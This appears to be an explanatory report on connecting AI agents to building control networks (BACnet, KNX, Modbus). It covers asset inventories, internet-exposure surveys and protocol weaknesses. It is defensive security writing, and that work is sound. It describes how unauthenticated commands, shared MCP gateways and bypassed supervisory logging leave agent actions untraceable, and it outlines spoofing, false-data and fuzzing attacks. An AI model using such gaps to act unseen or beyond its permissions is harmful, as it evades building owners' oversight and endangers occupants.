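# AI agents on building control networks: known weaknesses, safeguards and unnoticed communication between agents

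## How a building's control network works and where an AI agent connects

A building management system (BMS) is the set of computers, controllers and software that monitors and runs a building's equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, lists heating, ventilation, air conditioning, lighting, access control, fire alarms and energy management among its functions. In the United States, 60% of commercial buildings over 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) have a BMS, compared with 13% of smaller ones, according to NIST's *AI-Optimized Building Controls* project page.

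Engineers class a BMS as operational technology (OT), meaning computing that senses or changes physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) groups building systems with industrial control and transportation systems. OT used to be separate from other networks and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Cheap Ethernet and internet-protocol equipment has since replaced much of that hardware. Owners can now reach their systems remotely and link them to corporate networks, but the systems are much less isolated as a result.

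AI agents are the newest addition to these networks. They are programs built on language models that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools. NIST estimates that heating, ventilation and air conditioning use roughly 35 to 40% of the energy consumed by US commercial buildings. The trade that maintains this equipment is also short of workers. An agent that could read a fault log, work out the cause and correct a setting would help with both problems. Whether it is safe to let an agent do this depends heavily on the building's control network.

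The example throughout is an invented office block with 400 devices and 12,000 points. A point is one readable or writable value, such as a room temperature or a valve position. The heating and ventilation use the BACnet protocol, the lights and blinds use KNX, and the electricity meters use Modbus. Real buildings also mix protocols. *On Building Automation System Security*, by Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues, describes a two-building site with a BACnet network over Ethernet as its backbone. One controller connected the backbone to a slower serial BACnet network, and a second controller connected that serial network to a KNX network. A command to a KNX device could therefore cross both BACnet networks on its way.

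### One reading up, one command down

Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues divide a building network into three levels. The field level contains sensors, motors and valves. The automation level contains controllers that run schedules and coordinate equipment. The management level contains servers and operators' workstations.

In a meeting room on the fourth floor of the invented block, a wall sensor measures 24°C and sends the value to a controller, a small computer that runs the box feeding air into the room. The controller compares the measurement with the set point, the target temperature, which here is 22°C. It uses the difference to calculate a signal for an actuator, the motor that opens the air damper. More cool air enters, the sensor registers a lower temperature, and the cycle starts again. NIST calls this a "closed loop", because the output affects the next input, and gives cycle times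 from milliseconds to minutes. No higher-level computer is involved, so a controller can usually keep working alone if the network fails.

The controller also sends the reading upward, along a serial cable it shares with neighbouring controllers. A router at the end of that cable repackages the message for the building's internet-protocol network, which carries it to the supervisory server, the central machine that collects points, stores schedules and provides the operators' screens. The server records the 24°C in its history, checks it against any alarm limit and shows it on a floor plan. The operator therefore sees a copy of the reading that is some seconds or minutes old, depending on how often the server requests it.

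From there the copy may leave the building. Many vendors offer cloud services that gather data from all their customers' sites for dashboards, energy reports and fault detection. A gateway is a device or program that translates or relays between two networks or protocols. In NIST's model for internet-connected equipment, a gateway connects the local devices to other networks, and the onward link can be a corporate network, a private connection over the public internet, or a mobile network.

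A command follows the same path in reverse. An operator who finds the room too warm lowers the set point on the screen from 22°C to 21°C. The server sends a write request, the router passes it to the serial cable, and the controller overwrites the old value. The controller's loop then adjusts the damper to reach the new set point. Many systems also let a person command the damper directly, in which case the loop no longer corrects a bad choice. In NIST's model, control commands can also come in from the cloud, over the same links that carry data out to it.

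Door access works in a similar way. A badge reader sends the badge's details to a door controller, and an access control server approves or refuses them. If the server approves them, a control panel sends the command that unlocks the door.

### BACnet: objects and properties

BACnet is the most common language for these messages, with an estimated 60% of the market, according to Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues. A committee of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, began work on it in 1987 and published it in 1995, according to the OPC Foundation's *Introduction to BACnet*. The standard now covers nine kinds of network, and two are in common use. MS/TP, a serial version, runs on the cables between controllers, and BACnet/IP runs on the faster network above them.

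BACnet describes everything in a device as an object with properties. The temperature in the meeting room is an "analog input" object, whose properties include a name, a description, the units, the alarm limits and the present value, in this case 24°C. Each property has a data type and an access mode that determines whether another device may change it. A program reads or writes properties through services, which are actions that one device can request of another. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) counts 60 standard object types and 46 services. The object types extend well beyond heating to include groups of lifts, access zones and life safety zones. Only the device object is compulsory, and it holds information such as the vendor's name and the system status. Vendors may also add their own object types.

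A newcomer to a BACnet network can learn a lot by querying its devices, which supply the names, units and limits of their own points on request. But the names may not make clear what the points are. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, identify cryptic, vendor-specific point names and missing descriptions as a main obstacle to any kind of analysis. For example, one installer may have used "AHU3_SAT_SP" for the supply air temperature set point of air handler 3, and another, ten years later, may have given the same set point on air handler 4 a quite different name.

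### KNX: group addresses

KNX comes from electrical installation and grew out of the European Installation Bus, which merged with two other systems in 1999. It typically controls lights, blinds and room heating, and the KNX Association lists offices, schools, hotels and surgeries among its usual sites. It most often runs over a two-wire cable that carries both data and power to every connected device.

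Each KNX device has its own microprocessor, so the network needs no central computer. The devices exchange short messages called telegrams. A wall switch sends a telegram, and every lamp controller with the matching setting acts on it. If one device breaks, only the functions that depend on it stop.

KNX uses two kinds of address. An individual address gives a device's position in the network, so 2.3.20 is device 20 on the third line of the second area. A group address stands for a function and is the nearest KNX equivalent of a point. In the KNX Association's example, an office with two strips of lighting needs three group addresses: one for each strip and one to switch both together. Bendtsen, in *Tricks of the Trade*, assigns five to a single dimming function: one each for the switch, the dimming command, the brightness value and two feedback signals. This partly explains why 400 devices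 can produce 12,000 points.

Settings on each device, called flags, determine what a telegram does when it arrives. If the write flag is on, the telegram overwrites the device's stored value. In a switching device, according to KNX support pages, this opens or closes a relay. Installers may use the same group address for reading a light's state and for changing it, or use separate address ranges, as in an example from Siemens. Separate ranges make it much easier to let a program read the states without letting it change them.

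A telegram carries addresses and a few bytes of data, but not names such as "fourth floor, north blinds". Those are stored in the project file of ETS, the software that installers use to set up a KNX system, and if that file is lost, so are the names of the building's points. The cable is also slow, carrying at most 50 telegrams a second. A program that read 500 points one at a time, with a request and a reply for each, would fully occupy a line for 20 seconds.

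### Modbus: numbered registers

Modbus originated in factories in 1979. In buildings it tends to connect plant and meters. *IoT-Driven Building Energy Management Systems (BEMS) for Net Zero Energy Buildings* (Ab Halim, Alias and colleagues, 2026) mentions energy meters, solar panels and batteries. One device, the client, sends a request with a code for the action and the number of the item it wants, and the other device replies with the data or an error code.

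Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) sorts all data into four tables, each with room for 65,536 items. Two tables hold single bits, one read-only and one writable. The other two hold 16-bit numbers called registers, again one read-only and one writable. oneM2M's *Data model*, from a standards partnership for connected devices, gives an everyday use for each table: reading whether a switch is on, turning a device on, reading a temperature, and setting a value on a controller.

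The Modbus protocol does not indicate what a register contains. A reply of 215 could mean 21.5°C or 215 volts, and only the manufacturer's document shows which, because the link between a register and the equipment behind it is, in Modbus-IDA's words, "totally vendor device specific". The specification also numbers items differently in the data model and in messages. Item X is sent as X minus 1, so a program that gets this wrong reads or writes the neighbouring register. The specification also lets manufacturers lay the four tables over the same memory, so a value that looks read-only in one table can be writable through another. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* page now lists a later edition, V1.1b3, as current, but an installed meter follows whichever edition its manufacturer used.

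Gateways connect the three protocols in the invented block. One reads the Modbus meters and presents each register to the supervisory server as a BACnet object with a name and units. Somebody wrote that gateway's translation table by hand, and an error in it puts the wrong label on a real value for every program that receives the data through the gateway. The basic versions of all three protocols also let a connected device send commands without authentication, which means that the sender's identity isn't checked.

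### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own produces text. If a meeting room is too hot, it can suggest checking the damper, but a person has to do the checking. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of such a model as its hands, carrying out one suggested step after another, with the suggestions based on guesses about what is really happening. An agent can get information and carry out steps itself through tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), a paper on checking building designs, defines agents as autonomous systems that break a high-level task into a sequence of reasoning and tool use.

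Suppose a facilities manager in the invented block types, "The fourth floor is too warm every afternoon. Fix it without using more energy." An agent might list the equipment that serves the floor, read a week of temperatures, find that a blind schedule ends too early, look up the blind controller's manual, change the schedule and check the temperatures again the next day. The model would choose each step after reading the result of the previous one, rather than follow a sequence someone wrote in advance.

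The conventional optimisers that buildings already use take a fixed set of numbers and produce another fixed set, so an engineer can list in advance every point they will ever write to. An AI agent, by contrast, can write to any point its tools can reach. Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, so a buyer should ask which kind is on offer. NIST's research, for instance, uses "intelligent agents" for programs that learn how equipment performs and cooperate to cut costs, and such programs need not contain a language model.

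Language models suit buildings in that much of the knowledge about a building is text. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (2025), a paper on managing energy use in buildings, presents them as a way to make building data easier to interpret and controls more transparent. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found a shift from models that classify faults and answer questions to systems that plan and act through tools. None of the studies reported sustained operation in a building.

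Agents now usually get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. The MCP documentation compares the standard to a USB-C port, one socket for many devices. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a text description. The agent's software, called the client, gets the list and shows it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the client sends the request to the server. The server carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step.

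The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends that application developers always let a human refuse a call, but the protocol does not require any particular form of human involvement. An owner who wants a person to approve each change to a boiler therefore has to check that the chosen product works that way.

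### Three places to connect

An agent can reach a building's points through the vendor's cloud, through the supervisory server, or through a gateway that offers points as tools. This choice does not depend on where the language model runs. A model in a distant data centre can use a gateway in the building's basement if the two are connected.

An agent in the cloud works with the data that the building already uploads, and any command it sends goes through the vendor's service. This takes the least work on site, but the building must accept commands from outside, and the owner depends on the vendor for any record of what the agent did before a command arrived. Siemens, for example, publishes programming interfaces for its Building X platform. The MCP server that Siemens describes for the platform gives an agent the documentation of those interfaces but no access to building points. Knowing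 that a product has an MCP server is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent can access equipment, such as a chiller, or only documentation.

An agent gets the most information by connecting to the supervisory server, which holds the names, schedules, alarms and history. For example, according to its listing in Glama's directory of MCP servers, *trane mcp* links an agent to the Tracer SC+, a supervisory controller made by Trane. It offers eight tools covering buildings, equipment, points, alarms, schedules and trends, and it can only read data unless someone turns on a setting that allows set point changes. The danger of connecting at this level is that an agent using an operator's account on the server gets all of that account's access, which in the invented block might cover all 12,000 points.

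A gateway can bypass the server and communicate with controllers directly. On PyPI, the public library of Python software, the *BACnet MCP Server* page describes a small open-source program that does this. It gives an agent one tool to read a BACnet property and another to write one. A user can ask in ordinary English for a binary output to be switched on, and the program sends the BACnet request. The same developer also has an MCP server for Modbus on PyPI. Another PyPI package, *brick-bacnet-mcp*, adds labels to the raw points so that an agent can ask for all the air-handling units and get back each unit with its temperatures and set points. Its sample configuration collects values every 30 seconds.

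These programs are tiny. The September 2026 release of the first is a file of about 8 kilobytes, and one command starts it. A contractor with a laptop on the right network could have it running in minutes, perhaps without telling anyone. PyPI warns that it does not audit the packages it distributes. A gateway that writes directly to controllers may also bypass any limits and logging that the supervisory server applies to human operators.

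The gateway can also hide who is acting. Since July 2026 each MCP request has carried the client's identity, but in the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, this is only a software name and version number that the client supplies about itself. The controller receives an ordinary BACnet message from the gateway, without this information. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a tool server acts with its own credentials on behalf of many callers, so two agents that share a gateway look like a single sender to a controller.

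This matters in the invented block because its owner has bought two agents from different vendors. The energy agent adjusts heating and cooling, so it reads room temperatures and meters and needs to change set points and schedules. The maintenance agent handles faults and repairs, so it reads alarms, histories and manuals and sometimes needs to start a fan or move a valve to test it. Neither vendor designed its agent with the other's in mind, and both agents will use the same air handlers. If the maintenance agent opens a heating valve as a test, the energy agent may detect that a floor is overheating and lower the set points. The maintenance agent may then record the odd temperatures as a new fault.

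Neither agent has permission to act yet. The vendors are ready to connect them, but the point list is several years old and nobody on the staff is sure what all 400 devices are. What must the owner find out and do before letting either agent change anything?

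## Finding out what is connected and what the internet can reach

The owner has to start with an inventory, because every later safeguard depends on one. The owner can't restrict the energy agent to the fourth-floor air handlers without knowing which controllers run them, or close a remote connection without knowing it exists. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies in six countries, describes how to make an inventory of operational technology (OT).

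Planning the asset list starts before anyone opens a control panel. CISA asks owners to decide who will keep the list, who will collect and check the data, which areas and systems it will cover, and what counts as an asset. The last decision is easy to get wrong in a building that is about to get AI agents. If only physical devices count as assets, the list for the invented office block could include all 400 devices but neither of the agents.

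### What to list

CISA prioritizes 14 details about each asset. Six identify it: its asset number, manufacturer, model, role, physical location and network name. Four describe its connections: its IP address, its hardware address, the protocols it uses and the network services it offers. The other four are its operating system, its user accounts, whether it keeps logs, and how critical it is. The controllers for a fan that keeps smoke out of a stairwell and a lamp in a meeting room may be similar, but they should get very different criticality ratings.

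A building owner should also record the version of each device's firmware, the software built into it, because a published flaw usually affects only some versions. Each entry should name the person or company responsible for the device, which in a rented building may be the landlord. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a study of exposed equipment by the security company TrendAI, points out that tenants may have no control over their offices' heating and cooling.

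The inventory should then cover the routes into the network from outside, including cellular modems, accounts with vendors' cloud services and remote-access tools, which let a contractor operate a workstation from elsewhere. Claroty (2025), a company that sells security for physical equipment, lists unmanaged remote-access tools among the main risks to building systems. For each route, the owner needs to know who can log in, whether anyone still uses it and how to turn it off.

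An agent needs a longer inventory entry than a controller. The owner should record the energy agent's vendor and version, where its language model runs, and which gateway or MCP server gives it access to points. The entry should also list every password or key the agent holds, where the vendor stores it, what its account can change, and who can cancel it. The gateway needs its own entry. The inventory should show clearly whether both agents share a gateway or a key, because their commands may then look the same.

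The list should also include software that links agents to other services, such as n8n, which stores the credentials for every service its workflows use. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that the scanning company Censys found n8n on 113,926 machines exposed to the internet. Of those with a visible version number, 76.1% were running a release affected by at least one flaw with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10.

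### How to list it without disturbing the controllers

CISA recommends combining a physical inspection with a survey of the network. The survey needs care because some building controllers are old, have little memory or processing power, and can slow down or restart when they receive unfamiliar traffic or more traffic than they were built for. A scanner designed for office computers is a bad first tool because it tries many services on every address in quick succession.

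It is safest to start with documents, since reading them puts no traffic on the network. The supervisory server can export its point list. The KNX project file holds the group addresses and their names, and the Modbus gateway has its translation table. Contractors' handover files, drawings and old invoices fill some of the gaps. A language model can help, for instance by matching cryptic point names to the drawings, as long as it works on exported copies and has no connection to the live system.

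Someone then has to walk round the building, open each control panel, photograph the labels and follow the cables, because some equipment can't be identified any other way. Device identification is an optional function in Modbus (Cheek, 2026, *427 or 4 Devices?*), so a meter can work without ever reporting its make or model over the network.

The next step is passive listening. Many network switches can copy the traffic passing through them to a recording computer, which sends nothing to the controllers. A few weeks of recording will show which addresses exchange messages, how often and in which protocol. The recording can be incomplete, because two controllers on the same serial cable may exchange messages that never reach the switch, and a boiler controller may send very little in summer.

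Direct queries should come last and should only read data. The surveyor can begin with a spare or unimportant controller, query one device at a time at a low rate, and have someone present who can run the plant by hand. The rate should be low because many replies must travel over the same slow serial cables as the temperature readings, and a request broadcast to an entire BACnet network can prompt hundreds of replies at once. Some gaps will remain, and it is better to mark those entries "unknown" than to guess.

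### What owners usually miss

Inventories of connected equipment often miss cellular modems, small boxes with a SIM card that give equipment its own internet connection. A contractor may fit one so that an engineer can check a fault without driving to the site. Its traffic does not pass through the building's firewall, so the people who manage the firewall may never learn that it exists. *2026 State of the Internet* (Censys, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after attacks on US water systems, CISA warned that modems fitted by operators, vendors or system integrators (contractors that combine equipment from several makers into one system) may be undocumented and missing from routine scans. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers attacked were connected directly to a modem with no firewall in between.

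Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, found the same problem in British data. The organisation operating a device often doesn't know that the internet can reach it, because an integrator installed it and nobody added it to an inventory. He advises owners to ask their integrators which cellular devices they fitted and which SIM cards those devices use.

Modems are one such connection, and TrendAI describes another, in which facilities teams connect building systems to an ordinary business broadband line without involving the IT department. It also warns about forwarding rules, which are router settings that pass outside traffic to a device inside. Someone may have added such a rule years ago for vendor maintenance and then forgotten it. Default settings and contractors' mistakes can have the same effect, so CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*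 recommends regular contact with integrators, service providers and manufacturers.

Inventories also miss agent software, which is newer and can spread within weeks. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. According to Pogorelec, Censys saw two of these panels exposed to the internet six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. An owner who took an inventory every January could have missed the entire increase, so the list needs updating whenever a contractor finishes a job or a vendor adds an agent to an existing product.

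### How many systems are exposed

Several companies have tried to measure how common these problems are. Claroty analysed more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organisations, including offices, shops, hotels, data centres, factories and hospitals. In 75% of the organisations, it found devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers have already used. In 69%, it found flaws that attackers had used for ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. In 51%, devices with such flaws were also insecurely connected to the internet.

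The 75% is the share of organisations with at least one affected device, not the share of devices with these flaws. The organisations had about 880 devices each on average, so in principle about 400 affected devices, fewer than one in a thousand of those analysed, could produce that figure. The real share of devices is probably higher, but it can't be worked out from these percentages. Claroty also doesn't explain in its summary how it chose the 529 organisations.

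Censys sends requests to addresses across the internet and records which ones reply in an industrial protocol. In early 2026 it found an average of about 134,000 hosts (machines at distinct addresses), up from 129,000 in 2024. These include water, power and factory equipment as well as buildings. About 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration record usually lists the telephone company and not the organisation running the equipment. A researcher who finds an exposed controller there often can't tell whom to warn, so a building owner who has had no warning may still have exposed equipment. More than 80% of the hosts also ran an ordinary service such as a web page, according to Pogorelec, and an attacker might get in through that without knowing any industrial protocol.

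Building equipment makes up a large part of the total. An earlier Censys study, *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, over half of which used building protocols. Many exposed building systems run Niagara, a software platform from Tridium that brings heating, lighting and security equipment from different makers into one interface. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) reports 43,167 Niagara systems in June 2025 and 40,200 in March 2026. The count rose above 62,000 between those dates, and Censys could not explain why.

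Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security, gets a higher overall figure. Its *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports about 180,000 addresses a month during 2025 across 15 protocols, including BACnet and KNX. Modbus and Niagara accounted for around half. Worldwide counts for BACnet alone are harder to find. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) cites a scan from 2015 to 2017 that found about 11,000 BACnet devices and more than 20,000 using Niagara's protocol. The scan is too old to describe the present, but it suggests that the exposure of building systems is a long-standing problem.

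TrendAI used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for industrial equipment within a kilometre of each of 1,063 US data centres, which depend on constant cooling. After filtering 73,847 raw records, it reported 6,300 devices, 3,664 of them found through BACnet and 1,453 through Niagara. Each of the 6,300 is a combination of a device and a network service, and together they come from 3,991 addresses.

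The word "near" should be read with even more caution, because Shodan places each device at the location that an internet provider registered for a block of addresses, often a point in the city centre. The 6,300 findings fell on only 82 points on the map, and 423 of the addresses in New York had exactly the same coordinates. TrendAI acknowledges that a device could be in the data centre, in the office next door or elsewhere in the provider's area. The best evidence of data centres' own equipment is 16 devices from Vertiv and Liebert, brands that specialise in cooling and power for such sites.

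The same difficulty affects TrendAI's most striking result, that 13.1% of data centres with permits from 2021 onwards had exposed equipment nearby, compared with 4.9% of those with permits from before 2010. TrendAI suggests that hurried construction may be to blame, but the difference could also arise if more of the newer sites were close to the points where providers register their addresses.

### Why the counts differ

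Cheek's study of the United Kingdom found very different numbers of Modbus devices depending on the search method. In August 2026, a search for anything that replied in the protocol returned 427 results from 426 addresses, while a search on another platform for named products returned four devices. Most of the 426 addresses gave a valid Modbus reply, usually an error message, without disclosing a make or model, so a search by product name could not find them.

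The hundredfold gap has other causes too. The two searches ran on different platforms, and the second covered only products from Schneider Electric, the most common maker in the worldwide data. But someone who saw only the second result could easily have concluded that Britain had almost no exposed Modbus equipment.

Decoys, by contrast, inflate the counts. Security researchers set up imitation controllers, called honeypots, to attract attackers and study them. Cheek cites research estimating that decoys made up roughly 15% of visible industrial devices in April 2024 and 25% by January 2025. The share varies greatly by product and place. For one maker of cellular routers, decoys made up 15.6% of the results in Canada and 76.8% in Britain, so a correction based on one country's share would be badly wrong in the other.

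Cheek began with 1,030 British addresses across eight industrial protocols and three makers of cellular equipment. He removed 466 (45%). Of these, 271 were real devices rather than decoys, used by a single hosting company for its own connectivity product. Of the 564 left, 273 were building automation systems, 110 were cellular routers and only 26 were industrial controllers. He could trace just 11 to a named organisation.

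Umbelino's figure for the United Kingdom is about 2,600, more than four times Cheek's. Bitsight included more protocols and averaged its monthly results over 2025, while Cheek used data from a single month. Bitsight's country figures also count each pairing of an address with a protocol, so a controller that replies in both BACnet and Modbus counts twice. Bitsight filters out known decoys but expects some to remain.

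Even one company's figures can change. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported a Censys count of 145,000 exposed systems worldwide. Shodan showed about 110,000 at the time. Censys now gives 129,000 for the same year. In August 2026, Censys (2026) also removed hosts it judged were probably not real industrial devices.

Scans also miss real equipment. *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* (2020) examined traffic at an exchange point where internet providers connect their networks. Shodan had found only 64.3% of the hosts exchanging genuine industrial messages there.

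Claroty, Censys, Bitsight, TrendAI and Flare all sell security products or data, so they benefit from alarming numbers. TrendAI's recommendations repeatedly promote its own platform. However, Censys and Cheek both published corrections that reduced their totals, and the companies broadly agree that many thousands of building systems are reachable from the internet and that their owners are hard to identify. None of these figures gives the odds that a particular office block's systems are reachable.

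### Checking one's own building

An owner can find out more about one building than these surveys show. The owner can start by listing every public internet address the building uses, including those of separate broadband lines and SIM cards, and looking them up in Shodan or Censys. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, offers the same kind of information for free in its *Accessible ICS Report*, but the report covers only IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter type.

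A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing can be reached from the internet, especially for modems. Cheek found 67 cellular routers on British mobile networks through one platform, and 61 of them did not appear in any of the other data he had collected. He thinks the most likely reason is that their connections are intermittent, so a scan finds them only if it runs while they are connected. The owner should repeat the search on different days and with more than one service.

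If owners find something that can be reached from the internet, CISA advises them to decide whether it needs to be, and to work out what a change would affect before making it. In the invented block, the lift company's modem might also carry the emergency telephone in the lift car, in which case unplugging it would create a worse risk than the one it removed.

### The finished inventory of the office block

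After several weeks, the owner of the invented block has an entry for each of the 400 devices, and others for the connections, accounts and agents. Five of them might look like this:

| Entry | Location and connection | Responsible | Access | Effect of a fault or wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air controller, fourth floor | Ceiling; serial BACnet cable | Heating contractor | Supervisory server can change set points | Rooms too hot or cold |
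| Blind controller, fourth floor | Riser cupboard; KNX | Electrical contractor | Project file, with a copy held by the owner | Glare and extra heat |
| Main electricity meter | Basement; Modbus, through a gateway | Facilities manager | Read only | Wrong energy figures for staff and the energy agent |
| Cellular modem | Lift motor room; own SIM card | Lift company | Lift company's remote login | Loss of fault reports and emergency telephone |
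| Energy agent | Vendor's cloud; gateway in basement | Vendor; facilities manager can cancel its key | One key, not yet active | None until the key is active |

The owner can now see that the two agents would share a gateway, and that the lift company has a way into the network that the IT department did not know about.

Three signs suggest that the list is still incomplete. One is an address in the recorded traffic that matches no entry. Another is a payment or service that no listed connection explains, such as a monthly bill for a SIM card that nobody can find, or a contractor who phones about a fault before anyone in the building has noticed it. The third is a set point that changes when no person, schedule or program on the list could have changed it. This means something unknown is already sending commands, and it could overwrite the energy agent's changes.

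## What BACnet, KNX and Modbus let any connected device do, and what their secure versions change

A basic BACnet, KNX or Modbus command carries no proof of who sent it, so an unexplained change to a set point is hard to trace. The protocols' designers assumed a closed set of wires inside one building. Anyone who could connect had presumably come through a locked door, so checking them again seemed unnecessary. ASHRAE (2024), in an addendum that introduces such checks, still calls BACnet "fundamentally a protocol for the free interchange of information between devices".

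The basic protocols work as if every connected device were trustworthy. That assumption was reasonable when building networks were isolated, but they now have links to the outside.

### What any connected device can do

On a basic BACnet network, any device can ask a controller to change a writable property, and the controller normally does so if the new value has the right type. A KNX device whose write flag is set acts on any telegram that carries its group address. A Modbus device carries out any valid request for a writable register. KNX and Modbus messages also lack a counter or time stamp, as Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues point out, so a device will accept a copy of an earlier command.

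Besides changing a room temperature, these commands can restart a controller or set its clock in BACnet, and replace a device's program in KNX. KNX has an older, optional safeguard called access levels, which requires an eight-character key for certain operations. But the key travels over the cable unencrypted, so anyone listening can copy it.

The rest of the traffic is just as readable. A few weeks of lighting and door messages would show when each floor is empty, even though individual readings are rarely secret.

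Devices also identify themselves to anyone who asks. BACnet devices answer a broadcast request with their identity, and KNX gateways on an IP network answer a similar one. Modbus has no equivalent request, but even an error reply reveals that a meter is there. This helped with the owner's inventory, but it also lets an agent with a general-purpose BACnet tool find the boilers and the stairwell fans, whether or not anyone meant it to use them.

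### Why a controller cannot tell one agent from another

When the fourth-floor air controller receives a request to lower a set point from 22°C to 21°C, it can't reliably tell whether the request came from the supervisory server, the energy agent, the maintenance agent or an intruder's laptop in a riser cupboard. The message includes a source address, but the sender's own software fills it in.

BACnet gained information about the source of a value in 2014 and audit reporting in 2018, according to the list of changes published by ASHRAE SSPC 135, the committee that maintains the standard. On an unprotected network, logs of this information are only as reliable as the address that came with the message.

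This can cause trouble even without an intruder. If the maintenance agent confuses the third floor with the fourth, its command is still valid and the controller carries it out. The limits on each agent therefore have to be applied before a message reaches the controller, for example in the gateway. But a limit in one gateway does not restrict a second program that reaches the same controller by another route.

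### How common the weaknesses are

Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed published research on attacks against four wired protocols (BACnet, KNX, Modbus and LonWorks) and three wireless ones (ZigBee, Z-Wave and EnOcean), and sorted it into 14 kinds of attack. They found work on eavesdropping, forged senders, false data and denial of service (making a device or network unusable) for all seven protocols. The main underlying causes were missing authentication and encryption.

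The survey is good evidence that the weaknesses come from the protocols' design rather than one manufacturer's carelessness. It does not measure how often attackers exploit them in real buildings, since much of the work it covers took place in laboratories.

In an earlier experiment, members of the same team fed false temperatures into a system that combined KNX and BACnet. The readings in the management software changed, and the system wasted energy. An AI agent managing energy use from those readings would probably have made the same mistake, and its commands would have looked sensible in any log.

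### An accepted command may change nothing

In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, Verush (2026) examined a test rack at a security event in Thun, Switzerland, in April 2026. The rack held a Siemens BACnet controller and lamps connected through DALI, a lighting protocol. The controller disclosed its maker and model, and it offered services for writing values, setting the clock and restarting. It also disclosed the links between its objects, so Verush could get from a room's entry to the command for that room's lamps.

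Verush then sent a command to dim the lamps from 100% to 50%, and the software reported that the update had succeeded. But BACnet allows several commands for the same output at once, each with a numbered priority, and the controller follows the one with the lowest number. Verush's command had priority 8, and a command at priority 2 was already in force, so the controller could accept the new value without dimming the lamps.

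An agent that treats a "success" response as proof of a physical change will sometimes be wrong. It needs to read back the value in force and preferably check a sensor as well. A lower-priority command can also remain in the controller and take effect later. For example, if the energy agent tries to slow a fan while an operator's override holds it at full speed, the agent records a success, but the fan doesn't slow down until the operator ends the override that evening.

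BACnet priorities settle conflicts between commands but don't establish who sent them, so on a basic network they offer no protection against a sender that uses a strong priority. Verush examined one controller in a teaching rack and warns against generalising to all Siemens or BACnet systems, but the priority rules are part of BACnet itself.

### Messages that crash devices

Some devices also fail when they receive a message that doesn't quite follow the rules. In *BACnet or “BADnet”?*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested 20 products from nine manufacturers, of which 15 used BACnet and five used KNX. They tested each product for ten hours by fuzzing, which means sending a device many slightly wrong messages and watching for misbehaviour. They concentrated on parts of a message where the standard leaves some values undefined, because manufacturers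 may not have programmed a response to those values.

They found 26 previously unknown flaws, 18 in BACnet products and eight in KNX products. Manufacturers have confirmed 24 of them, and nine have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. All but three of the BACnet products and all of the KNX products had at least one flaw. Half of the flaws could stop a device or program from working. One router stopped forwarding messages until someone unplugged it and plugged it in again. In a real building, that failure would cut the supervisory server off from every controller behind the router.

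All five KNX products had passed the KNX Association's certification. Its tests cover only the values that the standard clearly defines, so a certified device can still fail on other values. ASHRAE confirmed a flaw in the rules for taking turns to send data on a serial BACnet cable. The flaw is in the protocol, so switching to another manufacturer's controller would not remove it.

The 20 products were not a random sample, and the researchers tested them in a laboratory with direct access to the network. They consider such access realistic because serial cables often run behind wall panels in hotel rooms and conference centres. Even without an attacker, a bug in a hastily written agent gateway could produce a malformed message.

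Marek, Oberli and colleagues (2025) found some of the same problems in test systems at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* describes six small building systems mounted on racks, with 27 BACnet devices from several manufacturers. One of the six systems uses the secure version of BACnet. A simulation calculates how room temperatures would respond to each valve and fan, so the controllers behave much as they would in a real building.

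In February 2025, security experts searched this equipment for flaws at a hackathon. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found devices that crashed on malformed BACnet messages. They also found web pages that could pass an attacker's commands to the device, ways to access protected files, open hardware test ports, and passwords and encryption keys built into the software. Marek and colleagues withhold the product names and the number of flaws because some devices were still vulnerable when they wrote.

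Most of these flaws have little to do with BACnet. A secure protocol would not help much if a controller's web page accepted an unchangeable password shared by every copy of the product. Secure versions solve the problem of unknown senders on the network, but owners still have to keep their devices up to date.

### BACnet Secure Connect

BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), added to the standard in November 2019, uses certificates to check that a device belongs on the network, instead of trusting any device connected to the wire. A certificate is a small file signed by a program called a certificate authority, which the owner or a contractor sets up first. Each device has a pair of matching keys and keeps one of them private. The other goes to the authority, which signs it and returns it as a certificate.

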